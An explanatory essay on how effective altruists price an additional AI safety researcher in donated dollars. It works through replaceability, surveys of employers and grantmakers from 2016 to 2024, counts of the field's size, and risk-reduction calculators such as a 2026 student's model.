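# Estimating the counterfactual value of an additional AI safety researcher

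## Defining what the number measures

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that humanity could not recover from. Since about 2017, people in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money, have tried to estimate what one more researcher adds to this field. They usually give the answer in donated dollars, because the question usually arises as a career choice. A software engineer who worries about AI can leave a well-paid job to do the research, or can stay and donate much of the salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. Suppose one more researcher does as much good as an extra $200,000 a year in donations. An engineer who could give $80,000 a year should then do research, and one who could give $400,000 should keep the job. The donation that would do as much good as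 the research is an exchange rate between people and money. Published estimates of this rate range from about $100,000 to more than $10 million, and they often measure different things.

Three organisations come up repeatedly in this discussion. 80,000 Hours (2026) offers free career research and advice, and now concentrates on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises large donors and has helped the foundation Good Ventures give away over $4 billion. It began funding AI safety in 2015. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, early-stage projects and, by EA Funds' count, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains the managers' decision to shut it.

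### From output to counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would happen if they did not. It is usually less than the value of the work the person visibly does. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved many of the same patients. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work equally well.

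80,000 Hours used the surgeon example from its early days, and sometimes concluded from it that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero. It withdrew that conclusion in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and apologised to readers it might have put off jobs at high-impact organisations. The article gave three reasons why the discount for replaceability is hard to pin down: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the candidate who loses out is free to do something useful elsewhere.

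It helps to put numbers on these, all of them invented here. Let a point stand for a fixed amount of useful research.

| What the calculation includes | Sum | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| The hire's own output | 100 | 100 |
| Less what the runner-up would have produced in the job | 100 − 70 | 30 |
| Plus what the runner-up produces elsewhere instead | 30 + 50 | 80 |
| With a 40% chance that the employer would otherwise have hired nobody | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 | 88 |

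Judging by the second row alone, the job is worth less than a third of what it seems. Counting what the displaced candidate does instead brings most of the value back. The last row combines the case where the post would have stayed empty, so that all 100 points are new, with the case where the runner-up would have filled it.

The final answer depends heavily on the figure of 50, which has to be what the runner-up adds in the other job after allowing for anyone they displace there. If the runner-up does unrelated work instead, the figure falls to zero and the final answer falls from 88 to 58. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* looks at the same quantity from the employer's side, noting that an organisation that hires someone who would have done good anyway gains only the difference between the good they do there and the good they would have done elsewhere.

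The table deliberately omits what the hire would otherwise have done with their time. For someone choosing between research and earning to give, the alternative is earning money to donate. Subtracting the donation from the value of the research and then comparing the remainder with the donation would count it twice.

Benjamin Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, worked through these effects in a podcast conversation with Arden Koehler, which Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, published with a transcript. Todd defines a replaceability factor as a person's true impact divided by the impact they appear to have. If the surgeon's 100 operations really add 10 lives, the factor is 10%. (As Koehler noticed, the scale runs backwards, since the most replaceable people have the lowest factor.) Four things set it:

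- diminishing returns, because the hundred-thousand-and-first doctor treats less urgent cases than the average doctor does;
- supply and demand, because an extra willing worker pushes wages down a little and employers then hire somewhat more people, though usually less than one whole extra person;
- differences in ability that pay does not reflect, as when two academics on the same salary produce very different amounts;
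- spillovers, meaning whatever the displaced person goes on to do.

Todd guessed a factor of about one half for the supply-and-demand part alone. Todd also thought the top candidate might plausibly have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replacement could remove at most half of the value. The effects partly offset each other, because a person who takes the job either frees a good substitute or has none and so is not replaceable.

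Koehler's objection to this, which is serious for AI safety, is that the displaced candidate has nowhere useful to go if good roles are limited. Todd accepted that a shortage of roles makes the hire more replaceable, but pointed out that the displaced candidate can nearly always earn to give, which sets a minimum value for the spillover. That minimum depends on how donations compare with research, so calculating it requires the exchange rate that the estimate is supposed to produce.

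Todd advised spending little time on replaceability because it might halve someone's impact, while other uncertainties are much larger. That seems right for a single career decision, and a factor of two is also small compared with the hundredfold differences between published estimates. The advice is less safe if replaceability can reduce someone's impact to almost nothing, which depends on what employers and companies do.

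### How often the job would have stayed empty

The most direct evidence comes from people who run hiring rounds. Open Philanthropy staff held an online "ask me anything" session, *AMA* (2023), while recruiting for more than 20 posts. Joshua Blake raised the usual worry that it might not matter which of the top applicants took a job. He reasoned that the roles would attract a large pool of people with similar values, so the best few should be about equally good.

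Eli Rose, who worked on the team that funds the growth of the field, disputed the premise. Rose said that in the team's past hiring rounds, it had often seemed that the team would have hired nobody without the top one to three candidates, and that some rounds did end with no hire. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grantmaking on AI governance and had run about four rounds, told Open Philanthropy's questioners that without the top few applicants there would probably have been no hires, or significantly fewer.

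These recollections come from people with a reason to think well of their colleagues. Rose also acknowledged that the pattern might reflect a mistake by Open Philanthropy, and guessed, without confidence, that its hiring bar had been somewhat too high. Such a mistake matters less for the counterfactual than for judging whether Open Philanthropy hired well, because an employer who wrongly rejects every other candidate still leaves the post empty.

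A bigger limitation is that the posts were mostly in grantmaking, research to guide grants, and support. The technical AI safety team had received 53 applications when Rose wrote, and Rose expected safety research jobs at AI companies to draw many more, partly because they pay better. Todd argued that having more applicants need not make each hire easier to replace. If ability is heavy-tailed, so that a few people are far better than everyone else, the gaps are widest at the very top, and the best of hundreds of applicants can still be much better than the second best.

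That only helps if the employer can tell which candidate is best. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, while even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance. If rerunning the same selection process would have picked someone else, the true gap between the hire and the runner-up is likely to be smaller than the gap in their scores. In the table, this noise would move the runner-up's 70 towards 100 but would not change the 40% chance of an empty post.

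There is newer evidence from AI safety itself that employers turn people away. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field in the last quarter of 2025, and concluded that organisations are extremely selective because they lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. This shortage makes a post more likely to stay empty, which raises the value of a candidate good enough to fill it. But a rejected runner-up may find no other supervised place, and a new junior hire takes up some of a mentor's scarce time, both of which lower the value of a hire. The shortage therefore raises the value of a senior hire who can supervise others, but may not raise that of a junior one.

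### How companies and funders respond

The calculation so far assumes that employers want a fixed amount of safety work. An argument from 2026 does not rely on that assumption. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety, since a model that misbehaves damages the brand and invites lawsuits or regulation. In a simplified model, a company keeps spending on safety until another dollar there brings it no more commercial value than another dollar spent on making its systems more capable. If a new employee or an outside researcher then supplies safety work that the company wanted anyway, the company needs to buy less of it. The counterfactual value of that work is therefore roughly zero, even if the researcher was the only good candidate for the post. It could be slightly negative if a committed researcher accepts less pay than the company would have had to offer someone equally able,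 because the company would probably spend the saving on capabilities.

The second part of the argument describes a slower process, in which visible failures make companies, governments and the public more worried, the worry leads to more safety effort, and that effort reduces visible failures until the worry fades. Research that prevents small failures may therefore replace effort that those failures would have provoked. The author compares this process to a thermostat but admits that the real adjustment is jerky and often late. The adjustment also stops once AI systems are able to take over, because a failure after that point may leave no one able to respond.

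The author applies the near-zero figure mainly to safety work with a commercial payoff, such as training models not to take harmful actions. It applies much less to work aimed specifically at existential risk, and the author exempts ambitious approaches to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), research on how to verify treaties, and policy advocacy. The author also thinks that even inside companies, people who care about safety probably do the work better than commercial pressure alone would require, and that some companies may spend more on existential safety than their commercial interests justify.

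Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, had taken nearly the opposite view of outside research in the 2023 session. Cotra argued that companies cannot hire everyone who could do useful work, so funding outside research adds to the total amount of safety work if it influences what companies do. The two positions differ over what limits a company's safety effort. Outside work adds to the total if the limit is the number of capable people the company can find, but partly replaces the company's own work if the limit is how much safety it considers worth paying for. Coefficient Giving holds that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety. That is a good reason to want more safety work, but it does not settle this dispute, because a company can underinvest and still cut back when others do the work.

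The 2026 argument includes no measurement of how much companies actually cut back, so it can't be used to set a general discount. But it does give a good reason not to apply the same discount to every researcher. In the invented example, the 88 points fall to 44 if companies would have paid for half of the work anyway, and stay at 88 if no company would have paid for any of it.

Funders also respond to a new researcher. A funder ranks the projects it could support and pays for them from the top until the money runs out. Suppose it can afford six equally expensive projects, worth 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 points, and a new researcher arrives with a project worth 100. The funder drops the project worth 40, which is nearest the funding bar, so the newcomer adds 60 points. It is easy to subtract the 90-point project instead and get 10, but the funder still supports that project. A newcomer whose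 project is just above the bar adds almost nothing, unless the funder had money to spare, in which case it drops no project.

The same reasoning applies to salaries. In the earlier example, there was a 40% chance that the post would otherwise have stayed empty, leaving its salary unspent. If that money would have gone to a project worth 20 points, the hire displaces 8 points of value on average, which lowers the total from 88 to 80.

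### Units to settle before comparing figures

Two people who agree on all of this can still publish estimates that differ by a factor of thirty because they use different units. The following points are worth checking before comparing estimates.

- Does it cover one year, three years or a career? At a constant $200,000 a year (again an invented figure), three years come to $600,000 and a thirty-year career to $6 million, with no allowance for people who leave the field.
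- Is it gross or net of salary? A researcher whose work is worth $500,000 and who costs $200,000 to employ has a gross value of $500,000 and a net value of $300,000. The net figure is the right one to compare with a donation if the salary comes out of charitable money. If a company pays it out of money that would never have gone to charity, the gross figure may be closer.
- Which researcher is it about? The marginal researcher is the next person to join the field, and is probably worth less than the typical one. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* observed that 500 people seem to have a lot more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, so dividing the field's total value by its headcount gives too high an answer for the next person in. An employer thinking of an outstanding recruit is pricing someone else again.
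- Does it already allow for replacement? Todd said that the people whom 80,000 Hours asked to compare extra staff with extra funding had tried to take replaceability into account. Anyone who then halves their answers for replaceability has applied the discount twice.
- Whose dollars are they? A sum can mean money in one employer's budget, donations to AI safety generally, or donations to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Someone who believes that a dollar for AI safety does ten times as much good as a dollar for those charities could describe the same researcher as worth $300,000 in AI safety donations or $3 million in donations to GiveWell's charities.

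## Asking employers and grantmakers for a price

The quickest way to price a researcher is to ask someone who hires or funds researchers what sum of money would be just as good. If an employer would refuse $200,000 to lose a staff member but would accept $400,000, that person is worth between $200,000 and $400,000 to the employer. Employers know things that outsiders don't, such as how good the other applicants were, and they can answer without any theory of how research reduces risk. But the trade is hypothetical, so they lose nothing by answering carelessly.

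### Surveys of employers, 2016 to 2018

80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) published the first prices, from an August 2016 survey of 16 organisations. Twelve respondents named the donation that would just make up for not having hired the last person their organisation took on. The mean answer was $505,000 and the median was $307,000, because a few very high answers raised the mean. The question did not specify whether the donation would be made once or every year. In a later correction, 80,000 Hours assumed that people in their late twenties stay in a job for about four years. On that assumption, the median is $77,000 a year if respondents had a single payment in mind, but it remains $307,000 a year if they meant an annual one.

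80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) used a more specific question in a survey of 38 people, most of whom responded at a leaders' forum in Oakland that August. The question was how much money, received today, would have made them indifferent to a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for three more years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) used a slightly reworded version in a June 2018 survey of 37 people. About two dozen people answered the question each time.

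| Three-year loss of a recent hire | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Junior, 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2 million |
| Senior, 2017 | $500,000 | $1 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | $380,000 | $3 million | $20 million |

80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar, although the senior median had tripled. The answers were so few and so widely spread that a handful of different respondents could move the median that far. The means depend even more on individual answers. Removing the highest answer lowers the 2017 senior mean from $7.6 million to $3.6 million, which implies that one respondent priced a senior hire at roughly $100 million.

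These prices are for staff at effective altruist organisations in general. The respondents worked at charity evaluators, animal welfare groups, community-building organisations and places that study AI. Typical junior hires included events organisers, administrators and web developers, and senior ones were chief executives and directors of research or operations. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* later conceded that the organisation's own language had helped to confuse readers, and argued that fields run short of specific skills and rarely of talent in general. We can therefore infer little about the price of an AI safety researcher from a shortage of operations directors.

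### Why the answers ran so high

Readers found the figures puzzling because the same organisations paid ordinary salaries and turned applicants away. Part of the explanation is that raising salaries is an expensive way to recruit. One respondent in 2017 guessed that raising pay by 50% might bring in 10% more hires, and several pointed out that existing staff would expect the same rise. For example, a hypothetical organisation with ten staff on $80,000 might have to raise everyone to $120,000 to attract an eleventh. The new hire would then cost $520,000 a year, of which $400,000 would go to existing staff. The organisation could value the eleventh person at $400,000 a year and still be right not to raise its offer.

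The wording also raised the answers. Respondents said how much compensation they would demand for a loss, and their budgets didn't limit that amount. An organisation with a budget of $1 million could demand $3 million, even though it could never pay that much. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it would have got different answers if it had asked what employers would pay out of their existing budgets.

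80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (May 2019) set out four further explanations, beginning with plain error, which it considered likely. Most respondents had thought for only a couple of minutes. It is much easier to picture the gap a colleague would leave than how the team would adapt or what else the manager would do with the time saved. Employers may also enjoy giving high valuations of their own teams. Some errors could instead have lowered the valuations, since a high figure might discourage donors, and respondents may have forgotten that junior staff grow into managers.

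High figures are at least possible. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities. A researcher who made those donations 3% more effective would add the equivalent of $3 million a year, far more than the cost of a salary and a manager's time.

Large differences between candidates could also produce high prices, especially after management costs are subtracted. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation.

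An employer may also give a high figure because it has little use for more money. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it wants to expand will turn down a huge donation to keep a useful employee, but mainly because the donation is worth little to it. Respondents did rate themselves as more short of talent (2.8 on a scale of 0 to 4) than of funding (1.5). But another answer from 2017 suggests that money still mattered to most of them: the median respondent thought that doubling their organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28% more good. For a hypothetical organisation with a budget of $1 million a year, the doubling would take $3 million. If the benefit is proportional to the money, the junior median of $250,000 corresponds to 2.3% more good and the senior median of $1 million to 9%. Those are believable contributions from one person in a team of about ten. An answer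 of $10 million would correspond to 93%, which is believable only for a much larger organisation or one that had almost no use for extra money. Easy fundraising therefore seems to explain the extreme answers better than the medians.

The remaining explanation is that keeping an employee saves the cost of finding another. Luke Muehlhauser had reported that Open Philanthropy often could not tell which research analysts would suit the job until about two months into an in-person trial. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a search that takes a month of senior staff time, valued at $100,000. Avoiding that cost would account for less than a quarter of the 2018 junior median and about 3% of the senior median, so it probably matters most for junior staff.

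80,000 Hours advised against relying on the precise numbers in career decisions. It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers either to create a new applicant or to distribute a sum of money among whichever organisations the employer nominates. The applicant would be as far ahead of the next best as the last hire had seemed before being hired. This version accounts for the runner-up the employer could hire instead, and it prevents the employer from treating money as useless just because it has enough funding itself.

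### A reworded survey in 2024

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 25 people three questions at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering for leaders of effective altruism's community-building organisations. All the figures here are means.

- Respondents wanted $89,000 to hire their second choice for a junior post instead of their first, and $455,000 for a senior post.
- To leave the post empty they wanted $272,000 for a junior and $1.45 million for a senior.
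- For the community to forgo a person with the lifetime impact of a typical hire, they thought it should receive $2.04 million for a junior and $7.31 million for a senior.

Comparing the first two answers gives a rough measure of replaceability. For both junior and senior hires, respondents judged that hiring their second choice instead of their first would lose about a third as much value as losing the post altogether, so they expected the runner-up to supply about two-thirds of the value. That fits badly with the idea that the second-best candidate is usually worth a small fraction of the best.

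The prices for an empty post are well below the 2018 means of about $1 million for a junior employee and $7.4 million for a senior one. But the 2018 question was about losing an existing employee for three years, during which that person could not work anywhere else, while the 2024 question was about a new hire and set no period. The drop is therefore weak evidence that employers had come to value people less.

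Vasco Grilo objected that the 2024 answers are inconsistent. Grilo divided the lifetime value of a typical hire by the advantage of the first choice over the second to get the number of jobs the person would need to hold. The result was 40 jobs for a junior and 16 for a senior. At three years per junior job and ten per senior job, those careers would last 121 and 161 years. Grilo used a junior advantage of $50,737, but the published results now give $88,737. The newer figure lowers the junior total to 23 jobs, or 69 years, which is still too long.

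David Moss, who wrote up the results with Willem Sleegers, replied that the right comparison is with an empty post, which gives a typical ratio of about five for both juniors and seniors. Moss added that people may become more valuable after their first job and may do good outside their jobs. Grilo answered that a post rarely stays empty, because the employer usually hires someone less qualified.

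Grilo's comparison is better if the runner-up finds nothing useful to do, and Moss's is better if each displaced candidate moves to another useful job until somebody fills a post that would have stayed empty. The lifetime figures are most believable for people whose skills are so scarce that posts go unfilled.

Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several later said they had felt rushed. One of the survey's authors guessed that if the valuations were misleading, the cause was more likely a wish to give socially acceptable answers than confusion, because differently worded questions had produced high figures for years.

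### Prices for AI safety work

In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 18 answers had a median of $2.5 million, with 10th and 90th percentiles of $350,000 and $8.2 million. Because this pays for a whole career, the median works out to $125,000 a year over 20 years if later work counts as much as work now. If later work is instead discounted at 16% a year, the median rate respondents applied to future donations, it works out to about $420,000 a year. Respondents also had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would cut that year's AI safety grants, and others that it would cut a health grant decades later.

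In 2021, Benjamin Todd gave much higher figures in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* for work on the long-term future (including AI safety) and on building the effective altruism movement. Todd would typically prefer a good person in a supporting role, such as a research assistant, machine-learning engineer or operations specialist, to an extra donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. To match a research lead, founder or grantmaker, he thought the donor would have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million.

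These prices apply to people who have already found such a job and suit it. In the same article, Todd valued the average community member's labour at $50,000 to $500,000 a year, an eighth of the range for supporting roles. Todd also estimated that about 240 supporting roles came up each year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career people who wanted them. Someone choosing a career therefore has to multiply the price by the chance of getting the job.

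The prices also depend on how much money was available at the time. Todd's estimate of the funds committed to effective altruism included $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year. When a movement loses that much money, it can spend what remains on better projects. Each dollar then does more good, so a researcher doing the same work is worth fewer dollars.

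Before FTX collapsed, when its founders were giving money away through the FTX Future Fund, a forum user asked in *Money vs talent* how much money a talented person was worth. One respondent valued a software engineer of median Google quality, committed to the cause and working on AI safety, at $1 million to $10 million a year, based on a couple of rough calculations that the respondent called extremely uncertain. The respondent also warned that the estimate did not justify spending $1 million a year to recruit each engineer, because doing so could have hidden downsides.

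In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a user called porby asked Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), who ran the fund, how much extra funding in 2028 would be better for the field than one more full-time AI safety researcher starting immediately. Lauro Langosco offered a "wild guess" of $500,000 to $10 million as a 90% interval, and said the answer depended heavily on the researcher. Daniel Eth estimated $1–2 million for a person about as good as the marginal researcher funders support, and showed the calculation.

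### Where the $1–2 million comes from

Eth assumed that a marginal alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year and that investments grow by 10% a year after inflation. A fund of $1 million would then earn $100,000 a year, enough to pay the researcher for ever without touching the capital:

$100,000 ÷ 0.10 = $1 million today

The question was about money in 2028, so Eth added five years of growth:

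$1 million × 1.1⁵ ≈ $1.6 million in 2028

Eth noted that no researcher works for ever, and that AI might end the career before retirement does. Assuming a thirty-year career lowers the 2028 figure only to about $1.5 million, because at a 10% discount rate, pay in the distant years adds little to the total. Assuming ten years lowers it to about $1 million, and five years to $600,000. The discount rate matters more than the length of a long career. At 5% a year, paying the researcher for ever would take $2 million today, or about $2.6 million in 2028.

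The calculation estimates what the researcher costs, with no estimate of what they achieve. It then assumes the research is worth the same amount, because a funder at the margin is by definition indifferent between supporting this person and keeping the money. The $1–2 million is therefore a gross value, and the net value is zero if donors also pay the salary.

Eth acknowledged in a footnote that someone only just worth funding may be worth much less on net, but thought that few people would be exactly at that point. Net value does rise quickly above it. A researcher whose work is worth $130,000 a year and who costs $100,000 has a gross value only 30% above the marginal researcher's, but on Eth's assumptions the net value rises from zero to $300,000 today, or about $480,000 in 2028. Eth thought that a decent number of people might be worth ten times the marginal figure, and that a hundred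 times would be rare but imaginable. Salary hardly affects the net value of people that good, but it may cancel most of the value of a typical newcomer.

The blogger Scott Alexander arrived at a much lower price by surveying readers with experience in AI alignment or in making grants for it. He asked them to compare various things that money could buy, using as the unit one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS, of typical quality for the programme. He received 61 responses and discarded 11, mostly from people who had failed a comprehension question. The median respondent thought $1 million in the hands of a capable grantmaker was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Alexander warned that the answers varied widely and rounded the figure to $100,000.

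One commenter noted that $100,000 was four to five times what it cost MATS to add a participant, which would make the programme look like a bargain. Another replied that an extra participant is likely to be worse than the typical one, and has usually already spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field that MATS didn't pay for. The first commenter agreed in general but thought the effect was small at MATS, because mentors there choose participants by different criteria, so there is no single ranking from best to worst.

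Alexander's $125,000 and Eth's $1 million in today's money could describe the same researcher, because Alexander's respondents may have subtracted the new graduate's salary. If they did, and funding that salary forever would take $1 million today, they valued the graduate at $1.125 million before salary, which is close to Eth's figure. Nobody asked them whether they did, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But an eightfold gap between two published prices can come entirely from whether salary has been subtracted.

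### The prices side by side

Figures for the three employer surveys of 2016 to 2018 and for Alexander's survey are medians, and those for 2024 are means.

| Source and date of answers | Type of person | What the sum covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2016 | Last person hired | One payment or an annual one, unclear | $307,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | Recent hire | Loss for three years | Junior $250,000; senior $1 million |
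| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | Recent hire | Loss for three years | Junior $450,000; senior $3 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | Person able to get a technical AI safety job | Career, in Open Philanthropy's money | $2.5 million |
| 80,000 Hours (Todd), 2021 | Good supporting hire | Each year, in donations | $400,000–$4 million |
| 80,000 Hours (Todd), 2021 | Research lead, founder or grantmaker | Each year, in donations | Over $3 million, often over $10 million |
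| *Money vs talent*, 2022 | Median Google-quality engineer in AI safety | Each year, in the FTX Future Fund's money | $1–10 million |
| Linch and colleagues (Langosco), 2023 | Additional AI safety researcher | Work from 2023 onward, in 2028 money | $500,000–$10 million |
| Linch and colleagues (Eth), 2023 | Marginal alignment researcher | Work from 2023 onward, in 2028 money, before salary | $1–2 million |
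| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | First choice instead of second | One hire, no period set | Junior $89,000; senior $455,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | New hire instead of an empty post | One hire, no period set | Junior $272,000; senior $1.45 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Person equivalent to a typical hire | Lifetime, in the community's money | Junior $2.04 million; senior $7.31 million |
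| Scott Alexander, 2024 | Typical graduate of a research training programme | One graduate, salary not specified | $125,000 |

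## Calculating the value from risk reduction and field size

An employer who names a price rarely explains how they arrived at it. The other method builds the value from separate estimates, each of which a reader can inspect and change:

value of a career = probability of catastrophe × share of that risk removed by one career × counterfactual share × people at stake × cost of saving a life

The counterfactual share adjusts for work that someone else would have done anyway. The last factor converts lives into dollars, based on what a donor would pay to save a life through an effective charity. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1%, one career removes a hundred-thousandth of that risk, half of the work would not otherwise have happened, and 8 billion people are at stake. The career then saves 400 lives on average. At $4,000 a life, it is worth $1.6 million in donations.

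Nobody can observe the share of risk that one career removes, so estimators usually guess the effect of the whole field and work out one person's part in it. To do this, they need to know how large the field is.

### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese has published two counts of people working in AI safety. His 2022 count came to about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

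McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He called the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. Some of the guesses look high. For example, he listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing transformative AI.

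Most commenters thought the total was too low. The list has only 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and it leaves out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. One commenter noticed that the new figures for past years were also higher than the old ones, and inferred that the current count might be 50–100% too low. That inference is weak because McAleese's new method counts each organisation's current staff in every year since its founding, which inflates the figures for early years.

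Published papers are better evidence of an undercount. A 2026 analysis used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, and found 999 safety papers at the two that had taken place that year. Of the 954 whose full text the analysts could retrieve, only 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on their list. Their search missed some links and their definition of safety was broad, but a count based on safety organisations probably still misses many people who publish safety research.

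More recent figures cover only part of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the safety staff at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, gives the number as about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their staff, and notes that the column does not define a safety role. Replacing the 105 technical and governance FTEs that McAleese listed at these companies with 373 would raise the total to nearly 1,400. A review of hiring needs in spring 2026 found no reliable count of the whole field.

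### Average and marginal value

In 2022 Jordan Taylor published a table of the expected value of an AI safety career under different views about AI and the long-term future. Taylor assumed the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. This gives the average contribution per researcher, but the next person to join probably contributes less than the average, as the commenter who gave the example of 500 and 1,000 people objected.

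Taylor accepted the point and added a correction, which assumes that each new person adds slightly less than the one before, by a constant percentage. That percentage comes from an estimate of how much the field would lose if it were half the size. For example, 1,000 people might have a 10% chance of averting disaster, while 500 would have had an 8% chance.

- The average person contributes 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 percentage points.
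- The second 500 people contribute 2 ÷ 500 = 0.004 points each.
- The next person, on Taylor's curve, contributes about 0.0018 points.

The average overstates the next person's value more than fivefold. If 500 people would have had only a 6% chance, the next person contributes 0.0065 points, and the average is much less misleading.

Returns may not diminish from the start. Another commenter imagined a brilliant researcher who could never solve the problem alone but might solve it with a whole organisation. In that case, the people who complete the team add more than those who started it, so the average value per researcher underestimates the value of the later additions.

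Researchers also differ greatly in ability, which complicates the estimate. Taylor argued that newcomers who cannot tell how good they will be should expect the mean contribution, which a few outstanding people raise. A later forum model assumes that 350 people together reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The mean reduction per person is then 286 in a million, but the median is only 31 in a million. Newcomers who learn early on that they are unlikely to be among the best should therefore lower their estimate substantially.

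### A fixed reduction for each doubling

The commenter who raised the marginal objection also proposed a different model, in which each doubling of all the research ever done, adjusted for quality, removes the same share of the remaining risk. If that share is *d*,

remaining risk = starting risk × (1 − *d*)^(number of doublings)

If each doubling of the total stock of research cuts the remaining risk by 5%, a risk of 10% falls to 9.5% after one doubling and to about 9% after two. Someone who adds 1% to the stock removes about 0.074% of the risk. When the stock is twice as large, the same person's work removes half as much.

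The Global Priorities Project built a similar online tool earlier. Users entered the total risk from advanced AI, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the research community would avert, and the community's size by the time dangerous systems arrived. One user said they were now confused about two other questions instead of the original one. Another objected that work done early is worth more per person, so the eventual size of the field may be a poor guide. One of the tool's creators guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

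The 5% comes from the commenter's illustration of 5–10% per doubling, not from data. It then became the default in a more detailed estimate.

### The Penn calculator

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator for comparing AI safety research with earning to give. The student wanted a minimum estimate that sceptical friends could accept, and chose inputs meant to be modest.

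| Input | Default | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Risk removed per doubling | 5% | The forum comment |
| Research added by one graduate | 1.7 quality-adjusted years | 3.6 years of work, weighted for inexperience |
| Research by the whole field | 15,000 quality-adjusted years | The student's estimate |
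| Counterfactual share | 30% | The student's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Births, extinction risk and a chance of recovery |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000–$5,500 |

The career is short because the calculator ends it when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by default around 2033. The student counted each of the first two years as 0.3 of a normal researcher-year and each of the next two as 0.7, based on data on how unevenly Norwegian academics publish. Only 1.6 of those next two years fall before AGI, so the total is 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7 researcher-years. The 15,000 presumably includes future research, since 1,100 people would need almost 14 years to produce that much.

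The student's estimate of the number of people at stake includes future generations but is far below the totals common in this literature. They assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which implies that about 165 billion more people would be born. They halved this figure because civilisation might recover from an AI catastrophe, then added the 8 billion people alive today to get about 90 billion.

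The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The graduate adds 1.7 years to 15,000, which at 5% per doubling removes about 8.4 millionths of the risk.
2. Multiplying by the 0.75% risk and the 30% counterfactual share gives about a 1 in 53 million chance that this career prevents a catastrophe.
3. Multiplying by 90 billion people gives about 1,700 lives.
4. At $4,000 each, they are worth about $6.8 million.

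The student reported $13.6 million, twice what the published inputs give. The student then reduced the value of health donations by about a quarter because AGI might arrive soon, which raised the donations needed to match the career to $18.4 million. Spreading that over 3.6 years gives the headline figure of $5.1 million a year. With the same discount, the published inputs give about $9.2 million, or $2.5 million a year.

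Starting from $6.8 million and changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Value of the career |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk of 0.38% | $3.4 million |
| Catastrophe risk of 3% | $27 million |
| Catastrophe risk of 25% | $230 million |
| 3% risk reduction per doubling | $4 million |
| 10% risk reduction per doubling | $14 million |
| Twice as much research by the whole field | $3.4 million |
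| Counterfactual share of 10% | $2.3 million |
| Only the 8 billion people alive today | $600,000 |

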